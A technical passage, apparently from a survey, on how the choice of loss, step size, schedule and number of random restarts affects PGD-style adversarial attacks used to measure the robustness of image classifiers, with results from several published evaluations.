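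Ma and colleagues looked for the same effect in CIFAR-10 models by running 20-step PGD on each half of the margin separately, either lowering the correct logit or raising the wrong one. On a model with standard adversarial training, each half was a weaker attack than the full margin. But on four other defences, raising the wrong logit alone was stronger than the full margin. Cross-entropy did about as well on these four as lowering the correct logit alone, which suggests that the correct logit dominated cross-entropy too.

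The margin decomposition (MD) attack has two stages. For the first 20 of 100 steps, it either raises $z_{\max}$ or lowers $z_y$, switching between the two from one restart to the next. For the remaining 80 steps, it maximizes the full margin. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and shrinks to zero.

| CIFAR-10 model | CE | CW | DLR | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 52.87% | 45.07% |
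| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 69.56% | 51.82% | 42.16% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 61.50% | 46.36% | 39.39% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 60.68% | 50.54% | 39.91% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 51.49% | 51.22% | 44.70% |
| JARN-AT1 | 19.36% | 50.15% | 20.57% | 17.32% |

The first four rows show the models on which one of the two terms in the margin loss gave a stronger attack than the full loss. JARN-AT1, which trains the model's input gradients to resemble natural images, looks more than twice as robust under the CW loss as under cross-entropy. Part of that gap may come from the set-up, since Ma and colleagues report five restarts for the cross-entropy attack but don't state a number for CW.

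MD also uses much larger initial steps than the PGD baseline, so its advantage may not come entirely from the loss. Two further experiments suggest that a good part of it does. On the interpolation model, 100 restarts of a 400-step PGD attack still left accuracy at 70.70%. When Ma and colleagues used the MD losses in SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, SPSA's success rate on that model rose from 24.8% to 40.3% with the same number of iterations.

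I'm less convinced that an attack has to rebalance the gradients first. Swapping MD's two stages reduced its success rate on the interpolation model only from 45.18% to 43.17%, while PGD with cross-entropy reached about 17%.

Ma and colleagues trace much of the imbalance to label smoothing, which trains a model to assign some probability to the wrong classes. When they added it to standard adversarial training, robust accuracy appeared to rise from 45.32% to 51.15% under PGD but fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%, under MD. The gain of almost six points under PGD was therefore not a real improvement in robustness.

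### Back to probabilities

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, wanted an attack cheap enough to run on a million images. They define the margin on probabilities again:

$$L_{\text{PM}} = p_{\max} - p_y,$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the highest wrong-class probability. Like CW, this is positive exactly when the model errs. Its gradient is

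$$\nabla L_{\text{PM}} = p_y \nabla(-\log p_y) + p_{\max} \nabla(\log p_{\max}).$$

The CW loss is the unweighted sum of untargeted cross-entropy and a targeted version aimed at the runner-up class. The softmax denominators cancel in this sum, which removes the other classes from the loss. The probability margin weights the two losses, so the other classes still have some influence.

The next table compares the directions of the four losses at two points. Each entry lists the weights on the gradients of the correct class, the runner-up and the third class, scaled so that the runner-up has weight 1.

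| Loss | Logits (3, 1, 0) | Logits (2.1, 2.0, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| CE | −1.37, 1, 0.37 | −1.61, 1, 0.61 |
| CW | −1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
| DLR | −0.33, 1, −0.67 | −0.83, 1, −0.17 |
| Probability margin | −1.16, 1, 0.16 | −1.02, 1, 0.02 |

Far from the decision boundary, the probability margin gives some weight to the third class, as cross-entropy does. Near the boundary, the probability margin concentrates on the top two classes, while cross-entropy spreads its weight even more widely.

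Xie and colleagues tested this loss on 29 of the most robust models on RobustBench. With plain PGD, it reduced accuracy more than CE, CW and DLR did on every model. Its advantage over the best of those three was often only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but it averaged 1.22 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

This loss does well even though the nearly identical $f_2$ failed on more than half of Carlini and Wagner's targets. This is partly because PGD has no constant $c$ to balance, and a small gradient alone does it little harm. Leaderboard models also tend to be much less confident than ordinary ones. On a very confident model, I expect the same rounding errors as with cross-entropy, but Xie and colleagues didn't choose models that would test this.

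The full attack, PMA, uses the new loss in MD's two-stage scheme, with 25 of its 100 steps in the first stage. Its results were within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's on all 29 models and slightly below them on two, and it took about 3% of AutoAttack's running time.

The new formula explains only part of this result. On the top CIFAR-10 model, PGD left robust accuracy at 71.94% with the CW loss and 71.76% with the probability margin, while PMA left it at 71.10%. With a single restart, PMA as the paper defines it begins by lowering $p_y$. The gradient of this loss is $p_y$ times the cross-entropy gradient, so the two gradients have the same signs. In effect, PMA runs cross-entropy for 25 steps and then changes to another loss.

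### Changing the loss during a run

Switching losses can help because an attack gets stuck in different places under different losses. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) illustrates this using a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes. The classifier gives the correct class a logit of 0.105 and the wrong classes −0.442 and −0.488. I use a distance limit of 0.55 instead of the paper's 0.4 so that some inputs within the limit are misclassified.

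The CW loss targets the second class because its score starts slightly above the third's. But within the perturbation limit, the second class can't overtake the correct class and gets no closer than 0.13 behind it. The attack goes to that point and stays there, since the second class is now far ahead of the third and remains the runner-up. The third class could have overtaken the correct class by 0.06. Cross-entropy starts with nearly equal weights on both wrong classes, shifts toward the third as its score rises, and finds the error.

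Antoniou and colleagues tested switching between losses on 25 adversarially robust models: 15 for CIFAR-10, six for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet. Every attack ran for 100 iterations with a fixed step size of ε/4 and no restarts. Each started from the unaltered image, so the attacks involved no randomness. The switching attacks divided the iterations equally between their losses, and each stage continued from where the previous one ended.

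Cross-entropy followed by CW beat either loss alone on all 25 models. It lowered accuracy by an average of 1.05 points more than the better single loss on CIFAR-10, about 0.8 points more on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 points more on ImageNet. Cross-entropy followed by DLR worked about equally well. Switching from CW to DLR gave almost no improvement, presumably because the two losses are very similar.

They also compared switching with other ways of using the same 100 iterations. One maximizes a weighted sum of the two losses throughout. Another maximizes each loss separately for 50 iterations, starting from the original image, and counts the attack as successful if either run causes an error.

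| CIFAR-10 model | CE | CW | Better of two weighted sums | Separate runs | CE, then CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 by Engstrom and colleagues | 52.24% | 52.59% | 51.59% | 50.75% | 50.29% |
| Model by Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 47.14% | 46.62% | 45.78% | 44.81% | 44.56% |
| GAIRAT | 66.67% | 60.40% | 60.86% | 60.14% | 59.78% |

Most of the benefit comes from using both losses, even in separate runs, which already beat either loss alone. Starting the second stage from the first stage's endpoint gains another 0.1 to 0.5 points across the 15 CIFAR-10 models. Running CW before cross-entropy was weaker than the reverse order on all 15, though still better than a single loss. This is consistent with the weights in the earlier table, since cross-entropy first pushes toward several classes and CW then concentrates on the one closest to overtaking the correct class.

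Antoniou and colleagues suggest that MD may work because it switches losses, rather than because it balances gradients. With MD's step-size schedule, their three-loss attack (CE, CW, then DLR) beat MD on 13 of 15 models, by an average of 0.15 points on those 13. None of the 15 is among the six models that Ma and colleagues identified as susceptible to imbalanced gradients. The experiment therefore shows that switching losses is enough on ordinary models, but leaves open whether it is enough on the models MD was designed for.

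### Is any single loss best?

Whether CW or DLR is the stronger loss depends on the models tested. With Antoniou and colleagues' fixed-step PGD, CW left lower accuracy than DLR on all 25 models, by up to 1.5 points. In the 43-model comparison, which used APGD, DLR instead had the lower mean. But those 43 models include more unusual defences, and one 21-point failure shifts the mean by half a point. I think CW is slightly better on a typical adversarially trained model and DLR is safer on an unfamiliar one.

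DLR can still overestimate robustness. On a model by Zhang and colleagues that uses a faster form of adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 47.97% with DLR, 47.44% with CW and 46.28% with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy was the strongest single loss on that model, but on GAIRAT it left accuracy 6 points higher than CW did. The probability margin has the best record on leading leaderboard models, but it has no comparable record on the defences where the other losses failed.

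I don't think an evaluator can safely pick one loss in advance. Cross-entropy followed by CW or DLR is a better default for a single run, since it needs no extra iterations and was never worse than either loss alone in Antoniou and colleagues' tests.

Attacks using any of these losses fail on some models because the gradients carry too little information. Croce and Hein found this with a defence by Xiao and colleagues that makes the classifier's output discontinuous. APGD overestimated the defence's robustness with both cross-entropy and DLR, while the gradient-free Square Attack, with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, reduced its accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images. Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4%.

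## Step size, its schedule and the number of iterations

Even with a suitable loss and informative gradients, PGD can miss adversarial examples if its steps are too short to reach them or too long to settle near them. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each iteration moves a pixel value by at most the step size α, so K iterations move it by at most Kα.

### How far the steps reach

Twenty steps of size α = ε/100 move a pixel value by at most 0.2ε. The value's allowed range is 2ε wide, and a value that starts at random near one edge may have to cross all of it. Crossing takes 200 iterations at this step size, compared with eight when ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255.

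Suppose the model is linear, each pixel value starts at a random point in its allowed range, and the best attack pushes each value to a particular edge of that range. With twenty short steps that reach at most 0.2ε in total, only the 10% of values that start within 0.2ε of that edge get there, and the average move is 0.19ε. FGSM moves each value by ε, straight from the original image to the edge. In the cat example from the first section, a coordinated move of ε changed the lead of "cat" over "dog" by 4.8. The twenty short steps change it by about 0.9, which is barely enough to overturn the example's lead of 0.9. An image with a lead of 2 would look robust to PGD, although a single FGSM step would break it.

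On a nonlinear model, the gradient can change sign during the attack, and each step back cancels a step forward. The total step length Kα, where K is the number of iterations and α is the step size, should therefore be well above 2ε, where ε is the perturbation bound.

### Steps that are too long

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so its steps don't shrink near a peak of the loss. For example, suppose a pixel value starts at 120, may range from 112 to 128, and gives the highest loss at 123. With steps of 2, it goes to 122, then 124, then back to 122, without reaching 123. With steps of 16, which is 2ε, it goes to 128, then 112, then back to 128. At that step size, every value with a nonzero gradient lands on an edge of its range, so the attack only tests corners of $S(x)$. Croce and Hein point out that a fixed step doesn't guarantee convergence even on convex problems, which have no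 misleading local optima.

Overshooting gets worse when an attack changes many values at once. Suppose the loss peaks when two pixel values have risen by a combined 4 levels. Raising each value by 2 reaches the peak, but raising each by 4 adds 8 in total and ends as far past the peak as the attack started below it.

The table shows robust accuracy under plain PGD with cross-entropy, from Croce and Hein's tests with 100 iterations and five restarts. Even with the smallest step, ε/10, an attack can move a total of 10ε in 100 iterations, so none of the attacks was limited by the total distance it could move.

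| CIFAR-10 model | α = ε/10 | α = ε/4 | α = 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% |
| "Free" adversarial training by Shafahi and colleagues | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% |
| Ensemble by Pang and colleagues (2019), ε = 0.02 | 7.27% | 5.96% | 17.23% |
| Defence by Mustafa and colleagues | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% |

The largest step gave the weakest attack on most models, but the strongest on the Mustafa model, by more than 9 points. Always using ε/4 would work well on the Mądry model but overstate the Mustafa model's robustness by a factor of three.

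### When PGD is weaker than one FGSM step

PGD can be weaker than FGSM when its steps add up to less than the allowed change. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) attacked small neural networks that detect phishing pages and malicious network traffic from tables of measurements, such as connection statistics, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They averaged the model's accuracy over ten values of ε, the largest allowed change, from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could change a measurement by at most 0.10. It left average accuracy at 0.725 on the phishing data, while FGSM reduced it to 0.610. On the traffic data, the averages were 0.733 for PGD and 0.692 for FGSM.

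PGD is supposed to improve on FGSM, so Rajhans and Khawarey varied the step size while keeping the number of steps at ten. These are their results for the traffic dataset UNSW-NB15, using a different sample from the one behind the figures above.

| Attack | Total reach | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε | 0.713 |
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
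| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

When ε = 0.30, ten PGD steps need a step size α of at least 0.03 to get from the original input to the edge of the allowed region. PGD was weaker than FGSM at every tested step size below 0.03 and stronger at every one above it, as one would expect if the smaller steps were too short to reach the edge. These are single runs on one small network, but the trend is consistent.

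Rajhans and Khawarey explain the result differently, but their explanation is wrong. They argue that at small ε the ten steps overshoot the allowed range and projection then keeps the attack from reaching the edge, but projection places an overshooting value exactly on the edge. They also say that ten steps of 0.01 use the full range at ε = 0.30, but those steps cover only 0.10. The attack therefore falls short of the edge at large ε, not small ε.

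They propose setting α to ε divided by the number of steps. This is better than a constant 0.01, but a value can't make up for a step in the wrong direction. If one of its ten steps goes the wrong way, it ends at 0.8ε. The same arithmetic applies to pixels, although they suggest the problem is specific to normalised tables.

### Why extra iterations stop helping

Once PGD has enough reach, running more iterations at the same step size often doesn't strengthen the attack. The pixel value that alternates between 122 and 124 will still be alternating after 1,000 iterations. Plain PGD computes each point from the previous one alone, so if the model is deterministic and the search returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same cycle forever. Even without an exact repeat, it tends to hover around one local peak at a distance set by α.

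Croce and Hein tested the effect of step size on four models, the Mądry and TRADES models for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes (2ε, ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/100) and tracked the highest cross-entropy loss so far on 1,000 test images. The loss levelled off after a few iterations at all but the smallest step sizes. It kept rising for longer at those sizes, which is consistent with steps of ε/100 needing 200 iterations to cross the allowed range of width 2ε, but the final results were no better. Without momentum, the curves had much the same shape, though the losses on MNIST were considerably lower.

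The number of iterations is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength. Going from 7 to 20 steps lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model by about 4 points, but further increases lower it much less. Gowal and colleagues tuned PGD against the version of that model on its public leaderboard. They measured an accuracy of 45.18% with 20 steps and ten restarts, or 200 gradient computations per image, and 44.51% with 1,000 steps and 180 restarts. The second attack used 900 times as many gradient computations to lower accuracy by another 0.67 points, and some of that drop presumably came from the restarts.

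### APGD: a step size that depends on progress

Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with large steps to explore $S(x)$ and makes them smaller when progress stalls. Croce and Hein fixed all its settings except the number of iterations, which the user chooses.

Each iteration first takes an ordinary PGD step to a provisional point $z$, then combines that step with the previous move:

$$z^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla L(x^{(k)}))\right)$$

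$$x^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\right)$$

Here $P$ is the projection onto $S(x)$. The second term in the lower equation is the momentum, which carries over a quarter of the previous move. The initial step size is 2ε.

Momentum makes such a large step less erratic. Take the pixel value from before, which starts at 120 and should end at 123. The first step has no previous move to use, so it goes to 128. The gradient then points down and $z$ is 112, but the value moves only to 128 − 12 + 2 = 118. Next, $z$ is 128 and the value moves to 118 + 7.5 − 2.5 = 123. Plain PGD with the same step would still be jumping between 112 and 128. (The exact hit is luck, but the narrower swings are not.)

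At certain checkpoints, APGD decides whether to halve α. It does so if either of these conditions holds:

1. The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint.
2. APGD did not halve α at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The second condition catches cycles that pass the first test. If the loss rises three times, falls back to where it began and repeats, it rises in 75% of the iterations without reaching a new maximum. The condition also gives the attack one full period to find a better point with a newly halved step size, unless the loss falls too often.

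After halving α, APGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps search a smaller neighbourhood, so it makes sense to start from the best known point rather than the latest one.

The checkpoints are at fixed fractions of the iteration budget. The first period between checkpoints is 22% of the budget, and each later period is shorter than the one before by 3% of the budget, down to a minimum of 6%. For 100 iterations, the periods are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 iterations long, which puts the checkpoints at 0, 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The next table shows how many times the loss must rise in each period to pass the first test, and what the step size would be if APGD halved it every time.

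| Period | Rises needed | α after halving at every checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 22 | 17 of 22 | 2ε |
| 22 to 41 | 15 of 19 | ε |
| 41 to 57 | 12 of 16 | ε/2 |
| 57 to 70 | 10 of 13 | ε/4 |
| 70 to 80 | 8 of 10 | ε/8 |
| 80 to 87 | 6 of 7 | ε/16 |
| 87 to 93 | 5 of 6 | ε/32 |
| 93 to 99 | 5 of 6 | ε/64 |

The published algorithm makes its last update at iteration 99, so halving the step size at the final checkpoint has no effect. At ε = 8/255, the smallest possible step is an eighth of one pixel level.

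Because the checkpoints scale with the budget, a 1,000-iteration run keeps its initial step size for 220 iterations. Its loss therefore rises more slowly than in a 100-iteration run but ends higher, so stopping it at iteration 100 is not equivalent to running APGD with a budget of 100. Croce and Hein tested APGD on the four models above with budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations. It reached a higher loss than fixed-step PGD at every budget, and almost always a lower robust accuracy.

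### APGD against six versions of PGD

The larger test used the same 43 models, 100 iterations and five restarts as the comparison of losses in the previous section. For each model and loss, Croce and Hein compared APGD with the best of six PGD versions, which used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. This comparison favors PGD, because an evaluator who didn't know the best version in advance would have to run all six.

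APGD matched or beat the best PGD version on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with CW and 35 with DLR. Most of the gains were small. With cross-entropy, APGD won on 30 models and tied on two, and 24 of the wins were by half a percentage point or less. On the Mądry CIFAR-10 model, it reduced accuracy to 44.56%, compared with 44.81% for the best PGD version. Its main advantage is that it needs no search over step sizes.

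With cross-entropy, APGD lost on 11 models. The difference was less than 0.1 points on five of them and between 2.2 and 6.8 points on the other six. Five of those six models come from the four defences on which Ma and colleagues found that half of the margin loss could be a better guide than the whole loss.

| CIFAR-10 model | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | PGD, 2ε, momentum | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
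| Feature scattering | 66.79% | 57.31% | 61.15% | 62.03% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.42% | 62.52% | 68.88% | 69.36% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 58.24% | 51.29% | 54.17% | 54.80% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, model 1 | 60.61% | 54.96% | 56.89% | 57.19% | 29.35% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, model 2 | 69.10% | 61.03% | 67.71% | 67.77% | 26.93% |

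Croce and Hein suspect that these defences make the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient steps. On such a surface, PGD with a step of 2ε works better because it behaves like an "informed random search" that jumps between corners of $S(x)$.

Their figures suggest that momentum is a large part of why APGD does worse. Adding momentum to PGD with the same 2ε step raised the measured accuracy by 1.9 to 6.7 points on these models, and APGD's results were within 0.9 points of the momentum version's on all five. Momentum damps the jumps that seem to help here. A better step size still would not have produced a good evaluation, because even the strongest PGD version in the table left accuracy at least 17 points above AutoAttack's figure.

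The choice among these step sizes does not explain the sixth large loss, on an MNIST model by Taghanaki and colleagues. All six PGD versions left accuracy between 20.2% and 20.7%, while APGD left it at 23.83%. With the CW loss, every PGD version reduced accuracy to zero.

### Signed steps, Adam and decaying schedules

APGD keeps the signed gradient and adjusts α. Another option is an optimizer that adjusts the step for each pixel value separately. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each gradient entry and a running average $v$ of its square, and moves by roughly

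$$\alpha \cdot \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + 10^{-8}}.$$

If an entry keeps the same sign and size, the fraction is close to 1 and Adam moves by about α, as a signed step would. If the entry keeps changing sign, $m$ approaches zero, so Adam takes smaller steps on oscillating pixel values without shrinking its steps on the others.

This probably explains why Gowal and colleagues found Adam less sensitive than the sign function to the choice of α. They also found signed steps more efficient on some models, such as those with sigmoid activations, which flatten out at large inputs. They give no reason, but the small constant in the denominator of Adam's update may contribute. A flattened activation can produce gradients of around 10⁻¹⁰, and Adam then moves by only about 1% of α, while a signed step keeps its full length.

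Gowal and colleagues recommend a decaying step size. Their usual starting point is Adam with the margin loss and α = 0.1, reduced to 0.01 halfway through the run and to 0.001 after three quarters. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the first value is about 3.2ε, so early steps can cross the whole allowed range, and the last is about ε/31. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the same schedule starts at ε/3. They stress that the right schedule depends on the optimizer, the model and the dataset, and advise tuning it with a single restart before using the remaining compute for more restarts.

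They found the common default of signed steps, cross-entropy and a constant α of about ε/10 suboptimal every time in a year of testing on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. This reflects their experience rather than a controlled comparison, since they publish no table that varies only the optimizer or only the schedule.

They do compare their tuned attacks with leaderboard results for the same number of gradient computations.

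| Model | Leaderboard attack | Tuned PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.62% (100 steps, 50 restarts) | 89.03% (100 steps, 50 restarts) |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 45.21% (20 steps, 10 restarts) | 45.18% (20 steps, 10 restarts) |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 56.53% (1,000 steps) | 54.05% (50 steps, 20 restarts) |

The tuned attack gained almost nothing on the Mądry CIFAR-10 model. The 2.5-point gain on TRADES is much larger, but that attack also replaced one long run with 20 short ones and could use a different loss. This result is good evidence against using 1,000 steps in a single default run, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a better step size.

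### Searching for the best settings automatically

An evaluator can also have a program tune the attack for each model. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) does this for the fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. FMN takes gradient steps that push the image toward an error. As it runs, it shrinks its limit ε on the size of the change by a few percent whenever the current image fools the model, and enlarges ε when the image doesn't. One run gives a minimum distance for every image, from which the evaluator can compute robust accuracy at any ε.

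The original FMN attack uses the margin loss and plain gradient descent with cosine annealing, a schedule that lowers the step size smoothly to zero. Mura and colleagues made these parts interchangeable, with a choice of three losses (cross-entropy, margin and DLR) and three optimizers (gradient descent with momentum, Adam and AdaMax, a variant of Adam). Gradient descent could use cosine annealing or a rule that cuts the step size when the loss stops improving. Standard software applies that rule to the average loss of a batch, so they rewrote it to give every image its own step size. Adam and AdaMax ran without a schedule, so there were 12 combinations in total.

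For each combination, a Bayesian optimizer tried 32 settings of the step size, momentum and other parameters to minimize the median size of the successful changes. It spread the first eight settings over the search space, then picked each of the other 24 using a statistical model fitted to the results so far. Mura and colleagues ranked the tuned combinations for 12 robust models and tested the top-ranked ones on 1,000 separate images per dataset.

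Gradient descent with cosine annealing and the DLR loss ranked first on six of the nine CIFAR-10 models and in the top three on all nine. Its best initial step size varied almost tenfold between models, from 0.031 to 0.299, so one fixed value would not have suited them all. The true spread may be wider, because five of the 27 top-three configurations on CIFAR-10 used the smallest step the search allowed, 8/255, and one ImageNet configuration used the largest, 10.

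The top-ranked configuration lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 points more than the original FMN attack on the CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, and by 1.9 to 2.6 points more on the three ImageNet models at ε = 4/255. These gains don't come from the step size alone, because the search could also change the loss and the optimizer, and the new version uses the sign of the gradient while the original scales the gradient to unit length.

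The improvement over APGD is less clear. Mura and colleagues report beating it on all but two of the 12 models, but their CIFAR-10 count uses whichever of three tuned configurations did best on the test images. The top-ranked configuration alone beat the better of APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with DLR on four of the nine CIFAR-10 models, tied on one and lost on four. It was 0.2 points stronger on average, or two images in 1,000. On the three ImageNet models, it won by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

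Tuning one combination took 263 seconds on a batch of 128 images, about 35 times the 7.5 seconds that one attack took. Nearly all of that time went into running the 32 attacks rather than choosing the settings. If the other combinations take about as long, tuning all 12 takes roughly 53 minutes. The evaluator has to repeat the search for every new model.

Once tuned, the attack finds a minimum distance for each image faster than APGD does. On 128 CIFAR-10 images, it took about 5 seconds and found a median distance of 0.053. APGD works at a fixed ε, so Mura and colleagues had to run it five times in a binary search, which took 18 to 20 seconds and gave a median of 0.054. At that rate, the time saved equals the time needed to tune a single combination after roughly 2,400 images. For all 12 combinations, it would take nearly 30,000 images, about three times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set.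 Tuning saves no time when measuring robust accuracy at one value of ε, since a single APGD run took about 4 seconds and needed no tuning.

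## Random restarts and starting points

PGD increases the loss from wherever it starts, so two runs on the same image can end at different points. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a single input value that can change by up to ε in either direction. The margin loss rises toward both ends of the range, but the model misclassifies the input only at the lower end. A run that starts in the lower half finds the error, while one that starts in the upper half stops at the upper end, where the model is still correct. Each restart gives PGD another chance to start in the lower half.

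### The effect of R restarts

Let $p$ be the probability that one run from a random start breaks a given input. In the example above, $p$ is 0.5. If the model is deterministic and the starts are independent, the runs are independent too, and the input survives $R$ runs with probability $(1-p)^R$. The expected robust accuracy over $n$ inputs is the mean of these probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^R.$$

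An input that the model misclassifies without any attack has $p = 1$ and contributes nothing.

For example, a test set might have 100 inputs, of which 40 have $p = 0.5$, 20 have $p = 0.01$ and 40 have $p = 0$. The table shows how many inputs in each group survive on average.

| Runs | Survivors, p = 0.5 | Survivors, p = 0.01 | Survivors, p = 0 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 40 | 79.8% |
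| 10 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 40 | 58.1% |
| 20 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 40 | 56.4% |
| 100 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 40 | 47.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40 | 40.0% |

Going from one run to ten lowers the accuracy by 21.7 points, and the next ten runs lower it by only 1.8. After these 20 runs, the accuracy is still 16.4 points too high, though an evaluator might think the attack had converged. The curve flattens because the attack has already succeeded on the easy inputs, so the flattening is weak evidence of how many hard ones remain.

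The success rate of a single run doesn't predict the accuracy after several runs either. In this example, one run breaks 20.2% of the inputs on average. If every input had $p = 0.202$, ten runs would leave an accuracy of 10.5% instead of 58.1%.

If each run from a random start breaks an input with probability $p$, an attack needs about $3/p$ runs to break it with 95% probability, or 299 when $p = 0.01$. Even unlimited restarts don't guarantee the true robust accuracy, because $p = 0$ both for inputs with no adversarial example and for inputs with one that the attack can't reach from any start. Against the Pang network, more starts with the same loss helped little, but a different loss broke every image.

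### A plateau on a real model

*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) tests whether changes to training that add little compute could replace adversarial training. One of its CIFAR-10 models combined logit squeezing, the penalty on large logits described in the first section, with random noise on the training images. Its accuracy was 52.3% under 20-step PGD on cross-entropy, compared with 45.84% for the model by Mądry and colleagues.

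They then tested the squeezed model with up to nine restarts. Accuracy fell to 50.84% with two restarts, 50.24% with four and 49.86% with eight, and a ninth did not change it. They concluded that accuracy had plateaued.

Under the formula, nine restarts are too few to show where accuracy would level off. Between the fourth and ninth restarts, accuracy fell by about 0.08 points per restart. That rate would fit a model with $p = 0.01$ on 8% of the images or one with $p = 0.002$ on 38%. With enough further restarts, accuracy would end near 42% in the first case and near 12% in the second.

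Adding steps had a much larger effect than adding restarts. With the CW loss, going from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy from 49.73% to 40.94%. Shafahi and colleagues describe this drop of almost nine points as slight, though they acknowledge that it leaves their model less robust than the adversarially trained one. They varied restarts and steps separately, so they didn't measure the effect of combining many restarts with many steps.

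### The logit pairing episode

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed logit squeezing and two other defences. The main one, adversarial logit pairing (ALP), adds a term to the training loss that penalizes differences between the logits of an image and its adversarial version. Clean logit pairing applies the same penalty to two random unaltered images, which usually belong to different classes. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing need no adversarial examples during training, so they take far less compute than adversarial training.

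Kannan and colleagues reported that an ImageNet model with ALP kept 27.9% accuracy at ε = 16/255. Their own adversarially trained model kept 3.9%, and the best earlier defence kept 1.5%. On MNIST, logit squeezing reached 86.4%, not far below the 93.2% reached by adversarial training.

The ImageNet evaluation used eight types of attack and reported the worst result, but no attack took more than 10 steps, and no step was longer than 2/255. A pixel value could therefore move by at most 20/255 within an allowed range 32/255 wide. The MNIST attack had the same limitation, with 40 steps of 0.01 in a range 0.6 wide, and it used only one random start.

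Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. They first used the evaluation code that came with the model and found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 reduced accuracy considerably. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. With a random target class for each image, the model classified 98.6% of images as the target class and 0.6% correctly. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

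Engstrom and colleagues also attacked a network with no defence. The attack needed more steps on the ALP model, but at ε = 16/255 both networks ended up with almost no accuracy, so ALP training had made adversarial examples slower to find without removing them. In plots of the loss around test images, the ALP model's surface was sometimes bumpier, with lower loss close to the original image, which may explain why the attack needed more steps.

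The 27.9% and 0.6% figures come from different models. Kannan and colleagues accepted the new result but said that they had measured their published figures on unreleased models. The released model was trained on clean images with the ALP penalty, whereas the paper mainly recommended combining ALP with adversarial training. The re-evaluation therefore shows that the released model had almost no robustness, but it doesn't measure how far off the original figure was.

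### Separating steps from restarts

Mosbach and colleagues tested all three defences on smaller datasets. Kannan and colleagues had not released models with clean pairing or squeezing, so Mosbach's group trained their own. For each model, they searched a grid of step sizes and iteration counts with a single start, then added restarts to the stronger setting. The last two columns below differ only in the number of starts.

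| Model | Default PGD, one start | Longer and more steps, one start | Same steps, many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training and ALP | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
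| Tiny ImageNet, released ALP model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

The perturbation limit ε was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps of size ε/30, the stronger attack took 200 steps of about 0.65ε, and the last attack used 10,000 restarts. On the other two datasets, the default attack took 10 steps of ε/8, the stronger attack took 400 steps of ε/4, and the last attack used 100 restarts.

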